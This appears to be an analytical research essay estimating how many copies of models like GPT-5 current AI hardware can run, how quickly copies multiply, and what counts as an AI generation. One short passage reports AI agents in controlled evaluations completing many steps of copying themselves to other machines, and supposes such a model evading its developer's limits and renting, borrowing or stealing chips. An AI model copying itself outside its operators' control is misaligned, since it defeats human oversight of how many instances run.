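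It isn't clear what counts as an instance in the 200,000 figure. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, so each of 200,000 instances would have to generate 1,100 tokens a second. Chatbots usually generate about 50 to 100 tokens a second per conversation, so the figure looks too low for a count of conversations, unless Epoch AI's token estimate is much too high. If the instances are loaded copies of the model's weights, each would have had only 2.4 H100-equivalents to run on, which seems too few for a model of this size. The 200,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

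At 50 tokens a second each, about 4.4 million conversations could run at once on 220 million tokens a second. This is consistent with the 80 million workers. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute processes about 8.4 tokens a second, so each conversation is about six times as fast. It can also run 24 hours a day, three times as long as an eight-hour working day. Each conversation therefore counts as about 18 workers, so 4.4 million conversations count as roughly 80 million.

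In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. If an agent takes no more computing power than an ordinary conversation, that is about 0.2 percent of the number OpenAI could already run a year earlier. OpenAI chose to use that many, and its hardware could probably have run many more.

### Counting in brains

An older method compares the hardware with the human brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software.

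At this rate, a brain does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for about 116,000 brains.

Epoch AI rounds 116,000 to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of seven million workers. But seven million is only about 60 times 116,000, or 70 times 100,000. A ratio of 500 would require an estimate of at least 50 million workers.

Some of the remaining gap comes from working hours. The token method compares a full day of computing with eight hours of human work, while the brain method compares it with 24 hours of brain activity. If the brain method also counted only eight hours per worker, OpenAI's hardware would match about 350,000 workers, and the gap would fall from a factor of 60 to a factor of 20.

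The rest of the gap comes from each method's estimate of the compute needed for a day's work. Epoch AI's median is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per worker, compared with 2.9 × 10^19 for eight hours of a brain. GPT-5 could need less because it does only part of what a brain does. A programmer's brain also controls a body and makes sense of its surroundings, neither of which helps with fixing a program. The brain estimate could also be wrong, as nobody has a good way to test it.

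The token method is more informative for a model that already exists, because it starts from work the model has done. The brain method is useful mainly for forecasting systems that don't exist yet.

The table gives the number of instances, by each unit, for a single server with eight H100s and for the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using to run its models. The first two rows are based on the illustrative assumptions that a loaded set fills eight chips and that each conversation runs at 50 tokens a second.

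| Unit | One server | OpenAI, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded set of weights | 1 | 60,000 |
| Conversation or agent | 73 | 4.4 million |
| Brain running all day | 2 | 116,000 |
| Worker, from METR's software tasks | 40 to 400 | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Worker, one GPT-5 token per human token | about 1,300 | 80 million |

### Earlier forecasts

Karnofsky forecast a much larger number in a 2022 Cold Takes essay. He wrote that whoever builds the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He used "human-level" to mean able to do more or less any intellectual task a remote worker could do.

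Karnofsky imagined a developer training an advanced AI around 2036 with 10^30 FLOP, then running each copy at 10^14 FLOP per second. The amount of computation used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, or to run 317 million copies for a year each. He took the framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to estimate the computing power needed for advanced AI. His figure for running each copy is about a tenth of that report's central estimate, which would give about 32 million copies instead.

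A training budget is a total amount of computing, so the number of copies it can run depends on how long each one runs. The 10^30 FLOP that would run copies for about a year each could instead run nearly 1.2 billion copies for 100 days, if the developer had enough chips to run them all at once.

Karnofsky's forecast no longer requires far more hardware than exists. Doing 10^30 FLOP in a year takes 16 million H100s running at peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. But at the 12 percent of peak implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, the same work would take about 130 million H100s. The forecast also depends on someone building an AI that can do almost any remote job with the amount of compute the forecast assumes.

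Later forecasters also assumed that the training hardware would be reused to run copies, but they often measured its output in tokens. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed that its training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies that the chips delivered about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At 10^12 FLOP per token, they could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. He expected the number of copies to rise to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

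Davidson's forecast for GPT-5 turned out to be low. Epoch AI's figure of 220 million tokens a second would be enough for 22 million copies at the speed Davidson used, about seven times his forecast. He had assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4, or about 5 trillion, while Epoch AI thinks it uses no more than 300 billion for each token, so it took much less compute to run than he expected. The comparison is loose, because Davidson counted only the chips needed for training and Epoch AI counted those that serve users.

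Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Together they could do the work of at least tens of millions of people. Other calculations from 2024 considered the first AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can do. They mostly estimated that its copies could do the work of between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of professionals. The low figures tended to come from dividing the available computing power by that of the brain, or from assuming that the AI would need many more tokens than a person to do the same work.

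The average of such estimates can depend heavily on the extremes. In one set of calculations covering possible arrival dates up to 2040, the plain average was 2.8 billion instances, but it fell to 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates.

### Updating the estimate

Newer figures for OpenAI's hardware make it possible to redo Epoch AI's calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of the computing power OpenAI used in 2025 went to running models for users.

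According to its documentation, the estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents was calculated from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power OpenAI disclosed, by working out which Nvidia chips would have been using it. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on rented computing power gives 1.64 million. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and steady growth from there to 1.74 million would put it at about 1.2 million by the end of September 2025, close to Epoch AI's earlier figure of 1.1 million.

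Half of 1.74 million is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in the original calculation. If nothing else changed, OpenAI could produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, and the median would rise from 7 million to about 13 million workers. The brain method would give 210,000 brains instead of 116,000.

This is an estimate of how many workers a larger fleet of chips could match if it ran GPT-5. Newer models may need more computing power per token, or fewer tokens per task, and either would change the result. The update also does little to reduce the uncertainty, because correcting the hardware changes the answer by a factor of 1.8, while the choice between 240,000 and 8 million tokens per working day changes it by a factor of 33.

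Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products in May 2026, or about 105 trillion a day, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That was about two and a half times the 1.3 quadrillion a month that Pichai gave for October 2025, according to CRN Asia.

Figures for Google's APIs alone are lower but have also risen quickly. Pichai (2026) said in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that they were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By late October the rate was 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day, according to ETV Bharat's Kannada-language report *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026).

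Google's figures are much better evidence of rising use than of how many people its AI could match. At 240,000 tokens per worker per working day, 105 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 440 million workers. At the 2.7 million tokens per worker that Epoch AI's median implies, it would be 39 million. But Google reports tokens processed, which would include tokens its models read. A model summarizing a long report in one paragraph might read 100,000 tokens and write 100. The total also covers every AI product Google runs, including the short summaries above search results.

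Per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI works out to about 15 workers, and its brain comparison to about a quarter of a brain. The table applies these ratios to larger amounts of hardware. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and the third row is based on the assumption that half of these run models for users. Half is probably too high for Anthropic, which spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

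| Hardware running models | H100-equivalents | Brains | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 480,000 | 116,000 | 7 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 210,000 | 13 million |
| Five large developers, end of 2025 | 3.1 million | 740,000 | 45 million |
| All AI chips in the world, May 2026 | 20 million | 4.8 million | 290 million |

The last row covers a hypothetical case in which every AI chip in the world runs a model like GPT-5. It is relevant because an AI can run on hardware other than its developer's. If the weights leaked, anyone with enough chips could run them. A company with an AI that could do most remote jobs might also outbid other customers for rented chips. Existing contracts would slow this, and a government worried about theft might forbid it. Estimates that count only the training hardware leave these cases out.

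Even if GPT-5 ran on all the chips in the world, it would be equivalent to 290 million workers, about 6 percent of the 5 billion working-age people Karnofsky uses for comparison. If one GPT-5 token were worth one token of human thought, the number of workers would be 3.3 billion. Both figures cover only the tasks GPT-5 can do.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect guide to how many conversations a chip can handle. They measure how fast a chip calculates, but in long conversations it is often limited by how fast it can read from memory. A chip that calculates twice as fast as an H100 but reads memory at the same speed counts as two H100s, yet it may serve few extra users. Any count of chips soon goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the world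 total in May.

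## How fast AI copies can multiply and what limits them

An operator with spare chips can start another copy of a large model in a few minutes. Once every chip is busy, the operator can't add a copy without shutting something else down. Over months or years, the size of an AI population therefore depends much less on the speed of copying than on how quickly people add hardware or find ways to run each copy on less of it.

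### What it takes to make a copy

To start a copy on another machine, an operator moves the weights there, loads them onto the chips and prepares the software to answer requests.

The time to move the weights depends on the file size. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, according to LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026). A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link of 100 gigabits a second can move it in 80 seconds. A fast home connection of one gigabit a second would take over two hours.

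Data centres can copy a model much faster because many machines can each send part of the file at once. They already do this in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights according to the results. Some chips calculate the new weights while others run the model, so the new weights must be sent across after every step. LMSYS cut this transfer from 53 seconds to 7.2 for Kimi K2 by having every training chip send a share of the weights. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that moves a trillion-parameter model from 256 training chips to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports a reduction from 60–90 seconds to about 4.

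Those copies were already running and only needed new weights. Starting a copy from nothing takes longer. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. One model with 30 billion parameters took 26 seconds to start its programs, 58 to load its weights from disk onto the chip and 23 for final preparations, such as setting aside memory for conversations.

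Loading takes up most of the start-up time only for large models. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, loading took 162 of the 236 seconds that a model with 235 billion parameters needed to start. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, found that loading took 5 to 11 percent of the total for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Other tasks, such as translating the model's code into a form that runs fast on the chip, took up the rest.

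Every server repeats much of this preparation even though the results are the same each time. Kim and colleagues built a prototype in which the first server to start a model shares its results with the others. In a test on only two servers, this cut start-up from about a minute or more to between 11 and 21 seconds. Yuan and colleagues made start-up up to seven times faster by running steps at the same time and reading the weights in larger blocks. Today's software therefore needs a few minutes to start a large model, and that time will probably fall.

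A new copy of a trained AI needs no further training. Hanson made the same point about uploads, which are software models of individual human brains, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A copy of an upload wouldn't have to grow up or learn a profession, so it could start work immediately.

Making a copy is also cheap compared with running one. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented computing power in 2025. If its hardware grew steadily over the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, at about $2 an hour each. At that price, making a copy, which takes five minutes on eight chips, costs about $1.35, and running it for a year costs about $140,000. Nearly all of an AI operator's cost is therefore in running the copy, whereas a human family finds it expensive both to have a child and to support it.

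### Filling the idle chips

Suppose a company has one copy of a model and enough idle hardware for 60,000 more, roughly the number of loaded sets of weights that OpenAI's chips could hold in autumn 2025. In each round of copying, every machine that has the weights sends them to one that doesn't, so the number of machines with the weights doubles. All 60,000 have them after 16 rounds, which take about 21 minutes at 80 seconds each. With another five minutes for start-up, every copy is running within half an hour.

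This example leaves out the bottlenecks in real networks. When Yuan and colleagues started as many as eight copies at once on the same server, each took longer to start because they competed for memory and other resources. But operators also have better methods than passing the file along in rounds. *λScale* (2025) describes a system that sends a model to many machines at once and lets them share the work of answering requests before the transfer is complete.

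During those 21 minutes, R is 2 and T is 80 seconds, so r is about 270,000 a year. The doubling then stops because the company has run out of chips. If it could continue at the same rate, the copies would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe within six hours.

OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, so using all of it to run models would roughly double the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it somehow took over the rest as well, it could run about 13 to 20 times as many copies as before either change. After that, any further growth would require new chips or less computing per copy.

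When the hardware is full, a new copy has to replace an old one. Yuan and colleagues shortened the interruption this causes by preparing the new model's software while the old model was still answering requests, but the new model couldn't load its weights until the old one had released the chips' memory.

### Who starts the copies today

Operators and their automatic systems start nearly all copies, usually in response to demand. Yuan and colleagues give four reasons for starting one: a user asks for a model that isn't loaded, requests exceed what the running copies can handle, the developer changes the weights or settings, or a copy has crashed. The first two can increase the number of running copies, but copies started for the other two reasons mostly replace ones that stopped.

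The same systems also shut copies down. Kim and colleagues describe services that start a copy only when a model has requests and stop it when the requests end, because the operator can't earn money from running another model on a chip that holds an idle one. Most models on these services get few requests, or get them in bursts separated by long gaps. The number of copies therefore rises and falls with the number of customers, however quickly an operator could make more.

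In controlled evaluations, AI agents have completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines. A model that copied itself outside a test might evade its developer's decision about how many copies to run, but it would still need scarce chips, which it would have to rent, borrow or steal.

### How fast the hardware is growing

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025 the total was 1.74 million, 17 times as many, so

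r = ln(17) / 2 ≈ 1.4 a year

At this rate, the hardware doubles about every six months. Even if the 2023 figure is exactly right, the 90 percent interval for the 2025 estimate puts r between roughly 1.25 and 1.53. Epoch AI points out that three year-end figures are too few to establish a stable trend.

The number of AI instances grows at the same rate as the hardware if the computing power per instance and the share of hardware that runs models stay the same, but either can change. In 2024, for example, OpenAI used more of its computing power for research and training than for running models. In 2025 the split was roughly even, so the hardware that ran models grew somewhat faster than the total.

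An r of 1.4 is about 3,500 times the 0.04 percent a year at which foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew over the long run. It's tempting to attribute this ratio to short AI generations. The formula r = ln(R) / T lets us split it into two factors, one for the difference in generation time and the other for the difference in growth per generation:

ratio of growth rates = (human T / AI T) × (ln(AI R) / ln(human R))

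With human generations of 26.9 years, the split depends entirely on what we choose to call an AI generation:

| AI generation | AI growth per generation (R) | Factor from generation time | Factor from growth per generation | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.11 | 27 | 131 | about 3,500 |
| Three months | 1.42 | 108 | 33 | about 3,500 |
| Five minutes | 1.000013 | 2.8 million | 0.00125 | about 3,500 |

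Shortening the generation from a year to three months quadruples the first factor and divides the second by four. If a generation is the five minutes it takes to start a copy, nearly every copy replaces another and R is barely above 1. The growth rate r of OpenAI's hardware is the same in all three rows because we measured it directly from the number of chips, which doesn't depend on the generation length T.

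The comparison also sets two years of rapid expansion at OpenAI against a forager average that covers 7,000 years of rises and falls. The hunter-gatherers whom Gurven and Davison studied grew by an average of 1.1 percent a year over much shorter periods, and OpenAI's hardware grew about 130 times as fast. For the Ache, the fastest-growing of these groups, the ratio is about 54. AI hardware is growing far faster than the human population in every case, but the ratio varies by a factor of 65 depending on which population we choose.

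### Cheaper inference

Inference means running a trained model. If developers can run the same model with half the computing power, an operator can run twice as many copies on the same chips. The number of copies that can run is proportional to the amount of hardware multiplied by inference efficiency, so the population's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of these two factors.

Forecasters used this approach in 2025 to estimate that AI research effort, meaning the research work all AI systems do, measured in human researchers, was growing about 25-fold a year. They estimated that the computing power available for inference was growing 2.5-fold a year and that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 2.30 a year, which add up to 3.2 and give a doubling time of about two and a half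 months.

Falling prices were part of the evidence for the tenfold figure. In late 2022, a version of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about 4 cents, one five-hundredth as much. But prices are an imperfect measure of computing power, because they also reflect profit margins and the falling cost of chips. If cheaper chips explain part of the price drop, multiplying that drop by the growth in hardware may count some progress twice.

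The 25-fold figure also describes what operators could do if they used all the savings to run more copies of equally capable models, which they often don't. When running a model becomes cheaper, developers can instead offer a larger one or let it use more tokens on each problem. The forecasters expected this and argued that better models would raise research effort even more than extra copies would. They may be right, but if developers choose better models over extra copies, 25-fold growth in research effort is a poor estimate of growth in the number of AIs.

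They put growth in human research effort at about 4 percent a year and concluded that AI effort was growing around 600 times as fast. That figure is the ratio of the annual percentage increases, 2,400 percent and 4 percent. The ratio of the r values, 3.2 and 0.039, is about 82. Both calculations are valid, but only the one that uses r can be compared with the 3,500 for foragers. Critics have also objected that the comparison ignores the better tools human researchers get each year, including more computing power.

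To see what such rates would mean, take Epoch AI's median estimate that OpenAI had the hardware to run 7 million human-equivalent workers in autumn 2025. A 500-fold increase would bring that to 3.5 billion. With r at 1.4, it would take

ln(500) / 1.4 ≈ 4.4 years

and end in early 2030. With r at 3.2, it would take less than two years. This is an illustration of the arithmetic and shouldn't be read as a forecast, since someone has to supply the hardware.

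If the whole increase came from hardware, OpenAI would need 240 million H100-equivalents just to run its models, 12 times as many as the whole world had in May 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres needed about 1.1 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent, so 240 million would need about 260 gigawatts. But chips are becoming more efficient. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over two years, while its power capacity grew about tenfold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. If computing power per watt kept improving by a third each year, the power needed would fall to about 73 gigawatts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), 10 gigawatts is roughly twice what New York City consumes, so 73 gigawatts would be enough for about 15 such cities.

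### Chips, power and money

OpenAI's computing power could grow so fast partly because the company started with a small share of the world's AI chips. The world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's grew more than fourfold. A company can't grow faster than the world total indefinitely, because its share would eventually reach 100 percent.

Epoch AI uses OpenAI and Anthropic to illustrate how chip supply limits growth. If the two companies together had 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year and reach around 80 percent within five years. Less than a year later, they would need more chips than existed.

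After that, their hardware could grow only as fast as the world total. If the world total kept tripling each year, r would fall from 1.4 to 1.1 and the doubling time would rise from six months to seven and a half. The 500-fold increase would take 5.7 years instead of 4.4, a modest slowdown. It is harder to say how long the world total can keep tripling.

How fast AI hardware can grow depends on money as well as factories. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. If the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the total, quadrupling their hardware every year would require total spending to more than double annually, even allowing for cheaper chips. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would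 exceed the world's present annual output within about seven years. Spending growth has to slow before then, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

The number of chips would keep rising even if spending stopped growing rapidly. In a year when the total triples, two thirds of the chips at the end of the year are new. If factories then made the same number every year, the total would rise by 67 percent in the first year, 40 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third. The percentage would keep falling unless factory output also rose, because new chips don't produce more chips. A human population keeps the same doubling time as long as births and deaths per person stay the same, which is possible at least until food or space runs short.

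Limited power capacity can also slow growth, because chips can't run until a data centre has enough electricity. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. It internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year. More efficient chips can make up some of the difference, so OpenAI's computing power could still grow about as fast as the world's total computing power has.

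The shortage of chips already affects prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which is owned by its competitor xAI and has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Using Colossus 1 lets Anthropic run more instances of its models without adding to the world's supply of chips.

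### Hanson's limit

Even with unlimited chips, someone has to want another copy enough to pay for it. Hanson worked out in 1994 where this would lead if people could upload their brains. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and can copy herself.

A copy of an uploaded lawyer would need a computer to run on, which it could buy with a loan. The original might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough as a lawyer to repay the loan and have a life it considered worth living. The same reasoning would then apply to the next copy. Each additional copy would lower lawyers' wages, but some uploads would keep copying themselves until wages fell to the lowest amount that any of them would accept.

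This could happen even if most uploads didn't want copies. One lawyer willing to copy herself without limit could fill the profession, and many of the previous lawyers would lose their jobs. Hanson expected growth to depend on how fast factories could build computers, how easily uploads could borrow and how quickly the economy could absorb new workers. He also thought total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so people who owned enough property or shares could become richer without working.

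He later described the lowest possible wage more exactly in an interview with Gizmodo, using the word "ems" for uploads. If people can make computers for ems quickly, competition pushes the wage for each job down to

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training / number of trained copies) + a small extra

where the extra is whatever it takes to get two capable ems to compete for the job. Suppose that it costs $10 million to train an em for a particular job. With 1,000 copies, each has to earn $10,000 to cover the training. With a million copies, $10 each is enough. An em with many copies can therefore undercut a rival with few.

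At $2 an hour, an H100-equivalent costs about $18,000 a year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that each one can run about 15 human-equivalent workers with today's AI, so the hardware for each worker costs roughly $1,200 a year. The 90 percent interval for the number of workers gives a range of about $30 to $21,000. These figures cover only work that the model can do. But if $1,200 is about right, a company could profit from running many more copies long after the price of their work had fallen far below a human salary.

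Hanson's argument doesn't apply exactly as written to today's AI models, which don't have bank accounts or decide whether to copy themselves. But a profit-seeking company will add copies as long as another one brings in more money than it costs, so the result is much the same whether or not the copy wants to exist.

Weak competition and government limits are better reasons to think growth might stop sooner. One company with no close competitors could earn more by running fewer copies and charging a higher price for each. Hanson allowed for this. He thought a group of copies might agree to limit its own numbers and that sellers would try to recover the cost of training. Governments could also tax or restrict copying, but Hanson expected such rules to be hard to enforce everywhere, because a country that allowed copying could go ahead without the others.

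The condition that computers can be made quickly matters even more now. If chips are scarce, companies bid against one another for them and the rent rises. A copy might still bring in only slightly more than it costs, but much of that cost would be profit for the chip's owner, and the number of chips would limit the number of copies. The 30 percent rise in rental prices suggests that the industry was in this position in 2026. Hanson's limit would apply instead if chip production caught up with demand.

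His argument also suggests that growth in AI numbers could harm people without violence. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* argues that machines raise human wages when they help people do their jobs but can eventually lower wages when they take over those jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do all the work people do. The number of AGIs could grow at least as fast as factories make new hardware, which would lower wages unless other capital or technology improved enough to compensate. People who lost their wages might still have savings, shares or government support, so falling wages wouldn't necessarily shrink the human population.

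### Hardware limits and forager deaths

According to Tallavaara and Jørgensen, the food supply set the long-run size of forager populations. Available chips limit the number of AI copies in a similar way, since both foragers and AI copies can multiply faster than their resources grow.

If that account is right, the ratio of 3,500 compares how quickly OpenAI obtained chips with how quickly the land in Wyoming and Colorado became able to support more people. The speed of reproduction has little effect on it. Making copies ten times faster, for example, wouldn't change OpenAI's side of the ratio.

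A larger AI population can help raise the limit on its own size, as farmers did when they cleared more land. AI systems earn money, and developers use it to buy more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI notes helps it secure more computing power. Foragers, by contrast, could do little to improve the climate, and heavier hunting often left less game for the following year. This difference is probably the best reason to expect AI numbers to keep growing much faster than forager numbers did, but it depends on AI remaining useful to the people who pay for it.

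AI populations would also recover faster from a disaster. A forager population might need decades to recover from losing 30 percent of its members. If 30 percent of a company's copies crash and the chips still work, the company can restart them within minutes. If the chips are destroyed, replacing them would take about three months at OpenAI's growth rate.

When foragers ran out of food, some of them died. An operator that runs out of chips can't start another copy, so requests have to wait, but no person has to lose anything. People would be worse off if data centres outbid them for something they also need, such as electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 1.5 million average American homes, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 73 gigawatts in the 500-fold example would be enough for about 58 million.

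## Whether a new model release counts as a generation

The calculated growth rate of OpenAI's hardware is the same whether an AI generation lasts five minutes or a year. But M, the number of AI generations in one human generation, can be about 11 or nearly three million, depending on which event counts as the birth of an AI.

A biological generation involves a parent and offspring that inherit traits from it and reproduce in turn. At least five events could count as an AI birth: starting a copy of a model, adapting a model to a special purpose, releasing a point version such as GPT-6.1, releasing a major version such as GPT-6, and training a new model from scratch.

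### Five candidates for a birth

Starting a copy passes all three tests. The new copy gets its weights from an existing file, and an operator can make further copies from it. Bacteria reproduce in much the same way, by dividing into two nearly identical cells. At five minutes per copy, M is about 2.8 million, but all of those generations have exactly the same weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually to make it better at a particular kind of work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, the software company Cognition made its coding model SWE-2.1 by fine-tuning a model from another company, Moonshot AI, whose weights are public. Moonshot's model is the parent because SWE-2.1 started with its weights, which training then altered. Cognition could fine-tune SWE-2.1 again to produce a grandchild. Of the five events, fine-tuning is the closest to a biological birth,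 but it has no typical interval. A developer might fine-tune one model a hundred times in a week and never train any of the results further.

Point releases are harder to classify, because we can't tell from a version number which weights the developer started from. Suppose a company trains a base model in January and releases version 1.0 in March, 1.1 in June and 1.2 in September. If each version started from the weights of the one before, 1.2 is three generations from the base model. If all three started from the January weights, they are siblings, each one generation from the base model, even though the release dates are the same.

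A major version usually brings a larger change, but the company decides which releases to call major. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released o1, which for just over three months led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language model performance. If OpenAI had named that model GPT-5, the "generation" between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been much shorter.

Model names don't always correspond one-to-one with sets of weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so counting names would count one model twice. In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-6" covered two models, GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and the smaller GPT-6 Luna for everyone else, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*.

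A new training run starts from random weights, so the resulting model has a parent only if data, code and methods count as inheritance. Lo and Zhao accept this kind of inheritance when they treat a cycle of training and deployment as one generation. In their model, the developers' design choices determine how faithfully a way of behaving passes from one generation to the next.

### Release intervals and the values of M

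M is the human generation time of 26.9 years divided by the interval between AI births. The table gives M for several intervals, most of them from OpenAI, which has the longest series of comparable names. The dates for July to early November 2026 come from OpenAI's list of releases. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives 17 November for GPT-6.2, and Epoch AI gives 11 December 2025 for a version of GPT-5.2.

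| What counts as a generation | Interval | M |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a copy | 5 minutes | 2.8 million |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 days | 1,400 |
| Any new GPT language model, July to November 2026 | 26 days on average | 375 |
| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | about 7 weeks | 200 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days | 131 |
| Shortest cycle in Lo and Zhao | 3 months | 108 |
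| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 days | 78 |
| Longest cycle in Lo and Zhao | 1 year | 27 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 days | 25 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 days | 11 |

With human generations of 25 to 33 years, the interval from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra gives an M of 23 to 31. The choice of AI interval matters far more than the choice of human generation length, since it changes M by a factor of more than 100 even if we ignore copying.

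The top rows are the least convincing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It could hardly have trained and tested a successor in seven days, so it was probably working on both at once. The 26-day average is also unconvincing, because it mixes models of different sizes that OpenAI sells for different purposes. Google released three Gemini 4 models between 11 and 18 November, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) presents Carbon as the model for the hardest projects and Hydrogen as the one for fast everyday work, so the two are siblings and neither replaces the other.

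The seven-week figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus was a competitor's model, not a descendant of GPT-4, so an M of 200 describes how often the companies overtake one another rather than the length of a generation.

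That leaves the intervals between flagship models from one company, which give an M between 11 and 131. Lo and Zhao's range of 25 to 120 covers all but the ends of this. They use human generations of 25 to 30 years, so their limits differ slightly from those in the table. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was more than twice their longest cycle, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived after slightly less than their shortest. The intervals of 877, 392 and 75 days don't establish a trend, because the first two run from one major version to the next and the last runs from a major version to a point version.

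Lo and Zhao's range is therefore reasonable for recent flagship models, although they present it as approximate and don't derive it from release dates. They also note that their limit on the amount of helpful behaviour that selection can sustain depends on how one defines an AI generation.

Some writers have much shorter generations in mind. Hendrycks suggests that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime, in a future where AI systems modify themselves, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand modifications an hour, M would be about 236 million.

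AI systems already produce their own successors on a small scale. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep successful changes for later generations. These versions fit the biological meaning of a generation better than product releases do, because each descends from an identifiable parent and can produce further versions. But an agent's code is mostly instructions and tools around a model, and rewriting it can leave the model's weights unchanged, so many revisions could change the system less than a single new training run would.

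### What a successor inherits

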